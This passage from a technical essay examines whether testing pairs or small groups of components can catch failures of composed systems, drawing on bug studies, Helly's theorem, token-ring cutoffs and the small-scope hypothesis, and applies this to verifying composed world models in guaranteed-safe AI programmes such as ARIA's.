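NIST counted conditions, so even a complete record of failures would not show how many components each one involves. Both of the microwave oven's conditions lie inside one control module. The opposite case, where one condition involves several components, is more worrying for anyone who builds systems from separately made parts. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google outage that needed only one condition but involved three systems. A deregistered monitor reported a resource usage of zero. A quota system treated the zero as the expected load of the service that manages user IDs, and cut that service's resources. The outage also affected YouTube and Gmail.

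A composition fault may not depend on any particular setting. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one subsystem used metric units and another, from Lockheed Martin, used US customary units. The units differed whatever the settings, so almost any test that ran the two subsystems together and checked the result could have exposed the fault.

The number of conditions limits the number of components only if testers treat the presence of each component as a factor. Each removable component that a failure needs then adds at least one condition, so a failure of degree 3 can need at most three removable components. Counts of features in product lines come close to meeting this requirement, because users can switch most features off. NIST's counts mostly do not. For example, every copy of a browser contains a page parser and a layout engine, so a bug that needs both can still appear in the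 data as a single condition, such as opening a particular window.

"We checked all the pairs" is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean pairs of settings or pairs of components. Suppose two components have ten on-off settings each. Eight tests are enough for pairwise coverage of the 20 settings, but testing every combination of them takes 2^20 tests, or about a million. A failure that needs two particular settings in each component involves only one pair of components, but its degree is 4. If settings combine roughly at random, the eight tests have about a 60 percent chance of missing it.

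### What remains without single-condition failures

Failures that need only one condition make up much of NIST's data, and a team that has tested each component alone should already have found most of them. The faults that composition adds are mainly among the failures that need two or more conditions. The table compares the usual figure for pairs, which includes single-condition failures, with the share of multi-condition failures that need exactly two. The last four rows count features, options or modules instead of conditions.

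| Data set | One or two, % of all failures | Exactly two, % of failures with two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 97 | 92 |
| NASA data system | 93 | 78 |
| Browser | 76 | 67 |
| Server | 70 | 49 |
| Network security | 62 | 54 |
| 98 product-line bugs, by features named | 78 | 61 |
| The same 98 bugs, by settings needed | 85 | 74 |
| 135 faults in C programs | 84 | 63 |
| Drupal modules | 99 | 83 |

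For the browser, the calculation is 47.5 / 71.4, because 71.4 percent of its bugs needed more than one condition and 47.5 percent needed exactly two. The usual figure must be higher in every row because it also includes single-condition failures, which pairwise tests are certain to catch. The server has the largest drop. Once every single-condition fault had been removed from it, testing all pairs of conditions would be certain to catch only about half of the remaining faults. Testing all triples would guarantee catching 82 percent for the server, 93 percent for the browser, and 91 percent for the 98 product-line bugs, counted by features named.

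So the headline figures make pairwise checking of a composition look better than it is. The corrected figures are still rough, because the number of conditions doesn't reliably identify composition faults. For example, the drug pump that failed under four conditions stays in the medical data, although all four describe a single device. The Drupal row is the most useful for composition, since its units are modules that different people wrote.

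Excluding single-condition failures also excludes some faults between components. Kolesnikov, Roth and Apel give a small example with two modules in *On the Relation between Internal and External Feature Interactions*. The module Base is part of every program and refers to code that only the optional module Batch supplies, so a program without Batch does not compile. A tester has to change only one setting to see this, but the fault lies between two modules. Some of the 41 product-line bugs listed with a single feature could be of this kind.

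Kolesnikov and colleagues count Base as a feature, so they treat this as an interaction between two features. They call it an interaction of "order one" because they define order as the number of features minus one. Their orders therefore differ by one from NIST's degrees.

### Which features interact, and when

Böhm, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) proposed recording two things about each interaction in their March talk *WIFI* ("What is a Feature Interaction?"). The cardinality is the number of features that interact. The formula specifies the valid configurations in which the interaction is present. A single number cannot record both, particularly when the formula contains an "or", as in these examples from their talk. The last column adds the interaction degree that follows from each formula.

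| System | When the interaction occurs | Features named | Settings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | CROSS_COMPILE and (WIN32 or OS2) | 3 | 2 |
| BusyBox | LFS and (HTTPD_BASIC_AUTH or HTTPD_CGI) | 3 | 2 |
| Linux | (SND_FSI_AK4642 or SND_FSI_DA7210) and not I2C | 3 | 2 |
| Linux | NUMA and (SMP or DEBUG_SPINLOCK or DEBUG_LOCK_ALLOC) | 4 | 2 |
| JHipster | (Microservice or Gateway) and UAA and Docker | 4 | 3 |

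The "or" makes a fault easier to find than one would expect from its number of features. If every feature were on in half of all configurations, independently of the others, four particular features would all be on in one configuration out of 16. The NUMA formula also contains four features, but it would hold in seven out of 16, because NUMA would be on in half of the configurations and at least one of the other three would be on in seven eighths of those.

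The "or" can make a repair incomplete. Böhm and colleagues note that one way to resolve an interaction is to forbid the configurations in which it occurs. A developer who has seen the Apache bug on Windows might forbid cross-compiling for WIN32 and think the bug is fixed, but it would still occur with OS2. One failing combination is enough to find a fault, but listing the safe combinations requires the whole formula.

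The JHipster fault can be said to involve four, three or two options, depending on how far one simplifies its formula. The formula includes four options, but three settings are enough to cause the fault, since either type of application will do. When researchers tested every configuration of JHipster within their limits, all those with UAA and Docker failed. The part of the formula in brackets therefore excludes nothing, and two settings are enough. Böhm and colleagues recommend simplifying each formula in this way, using the rules about which configurations are valid.

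Their talk also gives examples of failures that occur when interacting features are missing. A toaster with two slots works with two slices of bread or with none, but not with one. The interaction involves both slots, but a test with both in use would pass. In a small library for drawing networks, the code for undirected edges uses a "weight" that only the feature Weighted defines. The program therefore fails to compile when the two interacting features, Directed and Weighted, are both off.

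NIST's published tables give only the number of conditions, so nobody can recover the formulas from them.

### Machines and events in distributed systems

Some researchers have counted units that are closer to components. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. They drew the failures at random from severe reports dated 2010 or later. For each failure, they worked out the smallest number of machines on which the right events were certain to cause it, and the smallest number of events required. An event might be a user writing a file, a machine dropping off the network or an operator starting a service.

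| Number needed | Machines, % of failures | Events, % of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 23 |
| 2 | 47 | 50 |
| 3 | 14 | 17 |
| 4 or more | 2 | 10 |

Three machines were enough to produce 98 percent of the failures, although the systems usually run on far more. Of the failures that need more than one machine, 75 percent need two, while of those that need more than one event, 65 percent need two, so the same failures look simpler when counted by machines than by events.

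One of the HDFS failures needed three events, each of them routine. A user uploads a block of data, and the coordinating machine records that version 100 of the block needs a second copy. The user then appends to the block, which makes it version 101, but the coordinator's record still lists version 100. When a second storage machine starts, the coordinator instructs the first one to send it version 100. The first machine has only version 101 and rejects the instruction every time, so the block never gets its second copy. The failure involves three machines, but both storage machines run the same software, so it involves only two kinds of program, and a count of machines is not quite a count of components either.

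The order of events mattered in 88 percent of the failures that needed more than one event. An engineer who tested every pair and triple of machines with every pair and triple of events would still have to try the events in different orders.

The number of components in a failure can also overstate how many must be tested together to find the fault. Of the 198 failures Yuan and colleagues studied, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost access or data. In 92 percent of these, one part of the system reported an error that should have been survivable, and other code then handled it wrongly. In one case, a client with faulty memory reported that almost every block it read was corrupt, and the coordinator marked the blocks as lost for everyone without checking the report. Although several machines took part in such failures, simple tests of the error-handling code would have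 exposed the fault in 58 percent of the catastrophic cases. This agrees with Garvin and Cohen's finding that testers could have caught most apparent feature interactions without testing for interactions.

### Threads, variables and interrupts

Programs that do several things at once divide their work into threads, which are sequences of instructions that can run alongside each other. A concurrency bug appears only when the instructions of different threads interleave in certain orders. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Lu, Park and colleagues studied 105 such bugs from MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice. Seven needed one thread, 94 needed two, and two needed more than two. The remaining two depended on something outside the program, such as another program changing the same file.

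By this count, 96 percent of the bugs involve at most two threads. But Lu and colleagues also counted the individual operations whose order had to be right, such as reading a variable or taking a lock. Only 32 of the 105 bugs, or 30 percent, needed two operations or fewer, while 92 percent needed four or fewer. Someone could therefore use the same bugs to argue for or against the claim that failures are pairwise, by choosing whether to count threads or operations.

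In one Mozilla bug, three variables store the characters, starting position and length of a piece of text. One thread draws the text while another is halfway through updating these variables. The drawing thread combines new values with old ones and may crash. The bug involves two threads and three variables, and reading only one of the variables at that moment would be harmless.

Threads are a poor stand-in for components. Two threads often run the same function, as in a Mozilla crash where both were executing the code that closes down a script context. A single thread can also pass through several modules. *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a USB function that takes a lock and then calls a chain of functions, the last of which tries to take the same lock, so the thread waits for itself forever. Only one thread is involved,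 but the mistake is spread over code in several places, and a programmer reading any one of them could easily miss it.

Gong and colleagues studied 200 concurrency bugs that Linux developers fixed between January 2019 and June 2023. Of these, 28 needed one thread, 169 needed two and three needed more than two. This is very close to the 2008 result, but the count depends on what counts as a participant. In 55 of the bugs, a hardware interrupt also had to occur. An interrupt makes the processor pause its current work and run a special handler. In their analysis of deadlocks, they don't treat the handler as a separate thread, because it runs in the context of the thread it interrupts.

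Leaving interrupt handlers out of the count is reasonable for kernel programmers, but it can hide a participant. In one deadlock, the first thread holds lock A, and the second thread holds lock B and waits for A. An interrupt then stops the first thread, and its handler waits for B. This counts as two threads, although three separate activities have to coincide. If the same convention applies to all 200 bugs, counting the handlers could raise the number of bugs with three or more participants from three to as many as 58. In addition, 90 of the bugs occur only with particular hardware, and a device is surely a component too.

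The rare exceptions in these studies all came from the number of similar parts rather than a particular pair or triple of them. Yuan and colleagues found a Redis failure that needed more than 1,024 machines, because the number of connections had to exceed an operating system limit. A MySQL server kept crashing for users with 2,048 worker threads, because a monitor treated long lock waits as a sign that the server had hung. In Linux, a way of sharing resources that sped up work with 2 to 20 threads caused severe slowdowns with hundreds.

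### Failures between systems that each work

The study by Tang and colleagues is the closest of these to composition faults in the strict sense. They looked for failures in which each system behaves correctly by its own specification and the problem lies in how the systems interact. They found 120 in the bug reports of seven open-source systems that companies often run together. In one, the data-processing system Spark required every file size to be zero or more, but the storage system HDFS reported a size of −1 for compressed files, so Spark's jobs crashed. Such failures also caused 11 of the 55 incidents they examined at the cloud services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

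The researchers sorted all 120 failures under 15 pairs of systems, in which one system requests something and the other responds. The pair of Spark and the database system Hive accounts for 26 of them. Because the classification had no place for a third system, it doesn't show that such failures always involve only two. In one of the researchers' examples, Spark overwrote Hive's configuration while merging it with the configuration of a third system, Hadoop.

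The repairs are better evidence that faults involve pairs of systems. Developers changed code for 115 of the failures. In 79 of these, they changed code that deals specifically with one other system, usually in a separate "connector" module. This suggests that checking one connection at a time would have caught many of the faults. In the other 36, they changed general code that serves several connections, so the same mistake might have broken more than one pair.

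Checking even one connection takes considerable work. Tang and colleagues generated 422 valid and invalid data values, wrote them through the interfaces of Spark and Hive in different storage formats, and read them back through the same interface or another. This exposed 15 discrepancies, even though developers had already fixed many earlier problems between the two systems. In one, Spark's DataFrame interface could write small whole numbers in the Avro format but not read them back. The failure required that particular combination of interface, format and number type. A team could test Spark with Hive, and even cover every pair of settings, without trying that combination.

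The number of pairs can also be a problem when nobody controls which components people combine. Böhm and colleagues tell a story about a baby monitor app that called a phone number when it heard the child. It worked for months, until an automatic Skype update made the phone ask before every call whether to use Skype. With no adult in the room to answer the prompt, the call presumably never went through. There were about 3.5 million Android apps, or about six trillion pairs, and neither developer had much reason to test this one.

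### Interfaces, driving features and physical effects

Pairwise tests may not work as well at the boundaries between components as inside them. In the tests of NASA's Remote Agent that Kuhn and colleagues cite, pairs caught most of the planning bugs but only about half of the interface bugs. If interface bugs are the better guide to composition, we should expect pairwise tests to catch about half of composition faults.

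However, the Remote Agent's testers did not go beyond pairs. The bugs they missed may have needed either three or more factors or a value that was not on the list. Kuhn and Reilly report that pairwise tests found only 20 percent more errors than tests that used each value at least once, so most of the bugs the pairwise tests caught needed no interaction between inputs. They suggest that differences in complexity may explain why results vary so much between programs and parts of programs.

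In self-driving cars, the conditions that cause a fault can be hard to find even when the components are easy to name. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) treats a car's features as independent units that may affect one another in unknown ways. Its method searches for tests that break a requirement, guided by measures of distance, rather than covering combinations from a fixed list. On two versions of an industrial self-driving system, the method found more than twice as many interaction failures as either of two standard ways of guiding such a search. Engineers who knew the systems confirmed that these were real faults, which their own analysis of the features and requirements had missed.

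Engineers who study physical systems often count something different again. In a factorial experiment, they set each factor to a high or low level, measure the result for many combinations, and work out how much each factor contributes. Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the level of the other. With y(a, b) as the result when the factors have levels a and b, there is no interaction if

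y(1, 1) − y(0, 1) = y(1, 0) − y(0, 0).

A shortage of such interactions is only loosely related to how many components a failure involves. Suppose seven appliances each draw 2 amps from a circuit whose breaker trips above 13 amps. Each appliance adds exactly 2 amps regardless of the others, so an experiment measuring the current would show no interactions of any order. Six appliances draw 12 amps and run normally, but all seven draw 14 amps and trip the breaker. This is a failure of degree 7, even though all seven components work as specified.

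## Failures that no small subset shows, and theorems that rule them out

For any number t, one can design a system like the breaker that trips only at the seventh appliance, in which every group of t components works but the whole fails. So no number of failure reports can turn the interaction rule into a guarantee for the next system. The system's structure can provide a guarantee, because for some structures mathematicians have proved how large the smallest failing group can be.

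### Budgets, circles and parity

Suppose ten components each add an error of 0.12 to a result, and the result is acceptable if the total error is at most 1. Any eight components add 0.96 and pass, while any nine add 1.08 and fail. A team could test all 1,012 groups of one to eight components without seeing a failure. Those tests would give no information about whether the whole system passes, because any eight components add 0.96 however many the system has. Adding all ten errors gives 1.2, which shows that the whole system fails.

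Whether a covering array catches this failure is partly luck. Six tests can cover every pair among ten on-off components. In one such array, one test has all ten on and exposes the failure. If the tester swaps on and off in five suitably chosen columns, the array still covers every pair, but no test has more than five components on.

Errors that can go either way are harder to catch. If each error is equally likely to be +0.12 or −0.12, independently of the others, the total goes beyond 1 in either direction only when all ten have the same sign, which happens in one run out of 512. The complete system then has about an 82 percent chance of passing 100 runs in a row. But a shared cause, such as heat, may push all the errors in the same direction, and then the system fails whenever the room is hot.

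A deadlock caused by circular waiting needs every component in the circle. Suppose there are n processes. Process 1 holds resource 1 and waits for resource 2, process 2 holds resource 2 and waits for resource 3, and so on, until process n waits for resource 1. None can continue. If process 5 is absent, resource 5 is free, so process 4 takes it, finishes and releases what it holds. Process 3 can then finish, and so can all the others in turn. Even a test with all n processes often passes, because the deadlock occurs only if they all hold their first resource at the same moment.

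Programmers can prevent this deadlock by numbering the resources and having every process take its lower-numbered resource first. Processes then can't wait on each other in a circle, because each would hold a lower-numbered resource than the one it was waiting for, and the numbers can't keep rising around a circle. A reviewer can check this rule one process at a time, and it works for any n. Long circles seem uncommon in practice, since almost all the concurrency bugs that Lu and colleagues studied involved at most two threads.

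Parity failures arise when several modules each reverse the same thing, such as the sign of a number or the direction of an axis. Two reversals cancel, so the result is wrong whenever an odd number of these modules is on. Knowing all but one of the settings is never enough to predict the failure, because the last setting can make the count odd or even. With n modules, the interaction degree is therefore n.

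The four tests that covered every pair of settings for protocol, processor and operating system would miss a failure of this kind. One test includes none of IPv6, Intel and Windows, and each of the others includes two. A program that failed whenever an odd number of the three was present would pass all four tests, even though it failed in half of the eight possible combinations. Similarly, a program with ten switches that failed whenever an odd number were on would pass in all 512 configurations with an even number on, and those configurations cover every combination of settings for any nine switches.

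But parity failures are easy to find by other means. Ten random tests have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of all missing such a failure, and a tester will see it immediately by switching on a single module and leaving the rest off.

| Failure among ten on-off components | Interaction degree | Configurations that can fail, of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tolerance | 9 | 11 |
| Circular waiting | 10 | 1 |
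| Parity | 10 | 512 |

The degrees are almost the same, but the chance of finding the failure by luck varies enormously.

### Helly's theorem

Some compositions fail because their components have incompatible requirements. Each component works only with certain values of the variables it shares with the others, such as temperature and pressure, and the composition can work only if at least one combination of values suits every component. A requirement is convex if, whenever two points satisfy it, so does every point on the straight line between them. "Between 10 and 20 degrees" is convex, but "below 10 or above 20" is not.

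About a century ago, Eduard Helly proved that if every d + 1 sets in a finite family of convex sets in d dimensions have a point in common, then all of them do. So if a finite number of convex demands on d variables are jointly inconsistent, some d + 1 or fewer of them already conflict. *Helly's Theorem* (Amenta, De Loera and Soberón, 2015) surveys the many results that grew from this one.

With one variable, each demand is an interval, and checking pairs is enough. If the interval that starts furthest to the right overlaps the one that ends furthest to the left, the rightmost starting point is inside every interval.

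With two variables, checking every pair of demands is no longer enough. Any two of the demands x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ −1 can be met together. The point (0, 0) meets the first and second, (0, −1) meets the first and third, and (−1, 0) meets the second and third. No point meets all three, because x + y cannot be negative if neither x nor y is.

By Helly's theorem, if convex demands on two variables can't all be met together, then some three or fewer of them already conflict. Suppose there are four demands and every three are compatible. Then there are four points, P1 to P4, where each point meets every demand except perhaps the one with its own number. If the segment from P1 to P2 crosses the segment from P3 to P4, the crossing point meets all four demands. It meets demands 3 and 4 because P1 and P2 both do and the demands are convex, and it meets demands 1 and 2 because P3 and P4 both do.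 The same argument works for any other pairing of the points. If no such segments cross, one point, say P4, lies inside the triangle formed by the others. Those three points all meet demand 4, so P4 does too, and it already meets demands 1, 2 and 3. Induction extends the argument to any number of demands.

The limit depends heavily on the kind of demand. Amenta and colleagues give the following results, here worked out for ten variables.

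| Demands | Largest group that must be checked | With ten variables |
|---|---|---|
| A separate range for each variable | 2 | 2 |
| Convex, d continuous variables | d + 1 | 11 |
| Convex, d continuous and k whole-number variables | (d + 1) × 2^k | 192, if five are of each kind |
| Convex, d whole-number variables | 2^d | 1,024 |

The last row is Doignon's theorem, and *Tight bounds on discrete quantitative Helly numbers* (2016) notes that its 2^d cannot be replaced by a smaller number. For two whole-number variables, an example is the four triangles that each use three corners of the square with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Any three of these triangles share a corner, but all four share only the centre of the square, where neither variable is a whole number.

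On-off settings are also whole numbers, but the theorem provides no useful limit for them. With ten switches, a minimal conflict can involve 1,024 demands, each of which excludes a single configuration.

The theorem does not hold for demands with gaps. Suppose ten radios must share one of ten channels, and each has interference on a different channel. Any nine can use the channel where only the tenth has interference, but no channel works for all ten. Because there is only one variable, checking pairs would be enough if the demands were convex. But a demand such as "any channel except 4" is not convex, because it allows 3 and 5 but not the channel between them.

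The number of variables can also grow with the number of components. The shared error budget meets Helly's assumptions, but each of its ten components adds its own error as a variable. With ten variables, the theorem's limit is 11 demands, and one conflict does involve 11: the cap on the total, the 0.12 that each of nine components needs, and the requirement that the tenth error not be negative. Helly's theorem is most useful when many components place demands on a few shared quantities.

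Even then, checking small groups may not be the best method. A thousand demands on two variables form about 166 million triples, and if the demands are linear, standard optimisation software can check all thousand at once. The theorem also guarantees only that acceptable values exist, not that a running system will reach them.

### When a few processes can stand for any number

A different kind of theorem applies to systems made of many copies of one program. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues, 2013) defines a cutoff as a number c such that a property holds for systems of every size if it holds for all systems with up to c processes.

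The best-known cutoffs are for token rings. Identical processes form a circle, and one of them holds a token, which it must eventually pass to its neighbour. A process can take some actions, such as using a shared printer, only while it holds the token. Namjoshi and Allen Emerson first published these cutoffs in 1995, and Namjoshi (1998) presents them in *Ameliorating the State Explosion Problem*.

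| What the property concerns | Example | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each process alone | Every process that asks for a turn gets one | 2 |
| Each process and its neighbour | No two neighbours eat at the same time | 3 |
| Any two processes | No two processes use the printer at once | 4 |
| Two neighbours and any other process | Processes take their turns in order round the ring | 5 |

The proof works because a stretch of processes that the property doesn't mention behaves like a single process, in that the token enters, stays for a while and leaves. A property of two processes leaves at most two such stretches, one on each side. The two processes and two stretches make four, so checking a ring of four can prove that no two processes in a ring of a thousand will use the printer at once.

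Namjoshi's proof works only if every process runs the same code and the token travels in one direction. The property being checked must not refer to the "next step", because the number of steps in a circuit depends on the size of the ring. The token must also carry no information. If it carries even one bit, a ring of n processes can simulate n steps of a simple general-purpose computer. A programmer could then write processes that fail only when some computation halts, perhaps after a billion steps. No algorithm can decide in general whether a computation will halt, so no cutoff exists for such rings.

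Aminof and colleagues extend the cutoffs to other networks. For a property that must hold for every choice of k processes, the cutoff is 2k in a ring, and k + 1 when all processes connect to one another or to a central hub. These cutoffs cover only runs in which the token keeps visiting every process. If processes can choose where to send the token, there is again no cutoff for networks in general.

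The wording of a property can matter as much as the network. For example, the property that some two processes are, between them, next to all the others holds in a ring of six, where two opposite processes have the other four as neighbours, but not in a ring of seven. The 2k rule would give a cutoff of six, since the property refers to three processes, but it doesn't apply to this property, which combines "some" with "every". Two of the researchers had missed this restriction in an earlier paper, and they use the example to correct the mistake.

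A cutoff concerns small complete systems rather than small parts of a large one. In a circle of 100 waiting processes, removing any one prevents the deadlock, so the fault doesn't appear in any smaller part of the circle. But a complete circle of three such processes can deadlock in the same way. A tester can build a small version of a system whose components are copies of one another, but not of a system with 100 different components. Where a small version exists, testing it may reveal more than testing pieces of the large system.

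Researchers continue to find cutoffs for new kinds of system. *Tractable Verification of Model Transformations* (2026) derives one for programs that convert one kind of model into another, such as a class diagram into a database design. The theorem gives the number of objects of each class that a checker must consider. In an experiment testing this bound, the checker no longer found the counterexample when it was allowed one object fewer per class.

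### The small-scope hypothesis

Most systems don't satisfy the assumptions of any cutoff theorem, but engineers check small cases anyway. Daniel Jackson, who designed the modelling language Alloy, calls the justification for this the small-scope hypothesis. It holds that most bugs have a small counterexample, so checking every case up to some small size (the scope) will reveal most bugs. Like the interaction rule, this is an empirical assumption about the kinds of mistake people make. A clean result at a small scope therefore makes failures in larger systems less likely but doesn't rule them out, as a cutoff theorem would.

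In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, Marinov, Andoni and colleagues tested the bet on ten data structures, including search trees, heaps and linked lists. They made between 200 and 300 faulty versions of each by swapping operators, variables or method calls, then ran every valid input up to a scope of five or seven. For the search tree, this meant adding and removing elements in every tree with up to seven nodes, or 41,300 inputs.

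The tests detected between 89 and 99.6 percent of the faulty versions, and over 90 percent for eight of the ten structures. Many of the undetected versions may not have been faulty. The Fibonacci heap was one of the two structures with the lowest detection rates, and every undetected version of it that the researchers inspected behaved exactly like the original program.

They also compared all inputs up to a given size with an equal number of random inputs that could be one size larger. The complete set of smaller inputs usually did at least as well. It detected more faulty versions for five structures, the same number for three and fewer for two.

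One of the planted faults goes undetected when the scope is one node too small. Trees with up to four nodes are enough to run every line and branch of the code that removes an element. But the faulty version behaves differently from the original only when a certain loop runs twice, which takes five nodes, and the loop then never ends.

These results are good evidence about slips such as writing "left" for "right", which usually matter as soon as a structure is large enough to have both. They are much weaker evidence about capacity limits, which the researchers did not plant. A small scope would not have revealed the Redis failure that needed more than 1,024 machines.

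In practice, the choice of scope depends heavily on how much computation the checks need. For one of the heaps, going from scope six to seven raised the number of inputs from about 160,000 to 2.6 million. *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (2026) uses at most three entities of each type and ten steps, which are also Alloy's defaults, because this kept every check under a minute. For some designs, each extra entity per type multiplied the time by at least ten. A scope of three is too small for the five-node tree that exposed the endless loop, and for the four processes that Namjoshi's theorem requires for properties of any two processes.

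*Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) tried scopes of three to seven on 28 problems and also found three close to ideal. But it measured whether larger scopes led to smaller test sets, not how many faults the tests missed.

Small checks can also leave much of a program unexamined. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026) studied how open-source C and Rust projects use bounded model checking, which explores every execution up to a chosen length. Most checks covered their own small piece of code well, but the share of the whole project they covered fell as projects grew.

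For some programs, the hypothesis can be proved. *Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C* (2025) considers programs that do essentially the same thing on a smaller version of their input, and proves that if such a program fails on any input, it also fails on a small one. The argument resembles the one for token rings. If every large failing input contains a smaller failing input, one can keep shrinking the input until it is small and still fails. Capacity limits break this argument, because the smaller input no longer reaches the limit.

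### Warning signs in the structure

An engineer can often tell from a design that tests of small groups will mislead. The clearest sign is a shared resource, such as memory, network connections, electric current or an error budget. Dividing the capacity by the largest amount that any one component uses gives a group size that always fits, so passing tests at or below that size are no evidence that the whole system will fit. For the error budget, 1 / 0.12 is about 8.3, so the tests become informative only at nine components. It is usually better to add up the worst cases, or to give each component a fixed share and check that none exceeds it. With a share of 0.1 each, ten separate checks would prove that the whole error budget holds.

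Errors can compound along a chain, growing faster than the sum of the percentage increases at each stage. Suppose each stage enlarges the error it receives by 12 percent, and the system can tolerate a doubling. Six stages multiply the error by 1.97 and seven by 2.21, so the seventh stage breaks the limit, even though adding the percentages gives only 96 percent for eight stages. Errors can also build up over time. If two components together enlarge an error by 0.01 percent at each step, it doubles after about 7,000 steps, but a 100-step test of the pair will show almost no growth.

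Tests of small subsets can miss failures caused by feedback loops, because cutting the loop anywhere removes the failure. For example, three components in a loop might multiply a disturbance by 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5. Any two of them form an open chain, so a disturbance passes through once and grows to at most 2.25 times its original size. When all three are connected, each circuit multiplies the disturbance by 1.125, so it doubles in about six circuits and keeps growing. The three telephone features that turned one another off also formed a loop. To catch such failures, a tester has to include the whole loop in one test, so t must be at least the number of components in the longest loop. In simple cases like the numerical example, the engineer can instead multiply the factors around the loop and check that the product is below 1.

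Some warning signs are in the messages components exchange and the choices they accept. A token that only signals whose turn it is permits a cutoff of four or five, but no cutoff exists once the token carries even one bit. If ten components each accept a range of temperatures, checking every pair is enough to show that some temperature suits them all. If each component instead rules out a different one of ten radio channels, all ten components must be checked together. A designer who replaces a temperature range with a list of approved settings may therefore lose the guarantee that checking pairs is enough, even if every component still passes its own tests.

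## What checking small subsets of composed world models would establish

Dalrymple and colleagues want engineers to build world models from reusable parts. Even if every part is correct, combining them incorrectly could lead a verifier to approve a harmful action. A library of 50 optional components allows 2^50, or about 10^15, world models, which is too many to test them all. Checking every pair or triple of components seems like the obvious alternative.

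### What a guarantee requires

Dalrymple and colleagues define the safety specification as setting out how much risk society accepts. The world model must cover every future effect of the AI system that bears on the specification and, where feasible, should overstate what might happen. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc tests are at level 1, a standard set of tests at level 2, and tests that fill in a template at random at level 3. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can calculate after a finite time how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. A covering array would probably reach level 2 or 3, because its coverage figure measures combinations of settings rather than the system's possible behaviour. For example, ten tests can cover every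 pair of settings among 50 on-off components. That is 100 percent pairwise coverage, but the tests run fewer than one in 100 trillion of the possible configurations.

Any guarantee also depends on how accurate the world model is. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an AI system that is provably safe for n steps according to the model should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 10,000, this bound is 99 percent for 100 steps and 37 percent for 10,000 steps. A composition fault raises ε even when no component has become less accurate by its own specification.

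### ARIA's programme since 2024

ARIA's call for proposals of April 2024 lists three ways models should combine. A model may switch between regimes, as a river does between normal flow and flood. Two models may run side by side and have to agree at a shared boundary, or the output of one may set the parameters of another. The call's most ambitious goal was to combine models of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe into a single coherent whole. *Programme Discussion Report* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a workshop held a month earlier, where participants suggested that a route to "tractable compositional verification" might begin with a specification language that includes known techniques such as rely/guarantee reasoning, in which each part relies on certain conditions and guarantees others.

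ARIA has since dropped its plan to develop specialised AI systems for the programme and widened the mathematical toolkit instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it did so because general AI systems had improved faster than he expected. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. He also contrasted code that passes tests with code that carries a proof, which has to hold in all cases.

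ARIA's revised programme thesis of May 2026 makes cybersecurity the initial focus and gives the end of 2027 as the programme's end date. Composition is still central to the toolkit, which is to include ways of combining models and a "library of composability results". ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists active projects on the theory of composition, including one led by Matteo Capucci and another by David Jaz Myers. Capucci and Myers have together published a method for checking compositions that relies on proof rather than on tests of small groups.

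### Certifying the parts and the wiring

*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) sets out the method in algebraic form. The method gives each component a certificate with two conditions. If the component's state is safe and its input meets the component's assumption, its next state must also be safe. If its state is safe, its output must meet the component's guarantee.

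The wiring, meaning which outputs feed which inputs, needs its own certificate. This certificate must show that all the components' guarantees, together with an assumption about the outside world, imply every component's assumption and the whole system's guarantee. If all the certificates hold, a system that starts in a safe state stays safe as long as the assumption about the outside world is true.

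The feedback loop described earlier, whose three components multiply a disturbance by 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, shows what this adds to tests of pairs. Suppose the first component assumes that its input never exceeds 1. It can then guarantee an output of at most 0.5, the second at most 0.75, and the third at most 1.125. But the third feeds the first, whose assumed limit is 1, so the wiring certificate fails. A different limit scales all the figures equally, so no positive limit works.

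A world model with 50 components would need 50 component certificates and one for the wiring. The wiring certificate could require a large calculation because it involves every guarantee at once. Someone also has to find contracts that are weak enough to be true and strong enough to imply one another. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that many AI components have no formal specification, and cite techniques for inferring contracts automatically. Capucci and Myers cover ordinary state machines, some probabilistic systems and differential equations, but leave practical implementations to future work.

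### Factors, values, failures and oracles when the parts are models

Until such tools exist, teams may well rely on testing. Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam, and its world model combines models of rainfall, the river, the reservoir and a town's drains. The testing terms then have the following meanings.

| Term | Meaning for a composed world model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factor | A choice of component, or a condition under which the model runs | Which rainfall model to use; how full the reservoir is at the start |
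| Value | One option for that choice or condition | Rainfall model B; 90 percent full |
| Failure | A wrong prediction that could change the verifier's answer | No flood predicted where there would be one |
| Oracle | Whatever decides that the prediction is wrong | River measurements; a more detailed simulation |

A component often cannot be switched off. The river model cannot run without rain, so a tester who removes the rainfall model has to replace it with something, such as constant drizzle. The test result then depends partly on that replacement.

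If the composite misses a flood that would happen, the verifier may approve a dangerous action. Predicting a flood that would not happen is less serious, because it may lead the verifier to reject a harmless action. A crash is the least worrying failure because everyone can see it.

An oracle, the means of judging whether a result is correct, is harder to find here than in ordinary software testing. Engineers use the world model to judge whether the AI system's actions lead to harm, so they need something else to check the world model against. They can check that water does not vanish between the river and the drains, or compare the composite with a slower, more detailed simulation. They can also compare it with measurements, but these exist only for situations that have already occurred, and a safety specification is largely about situations that people hope will never occur.

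### Fifty components, in pairs and all together

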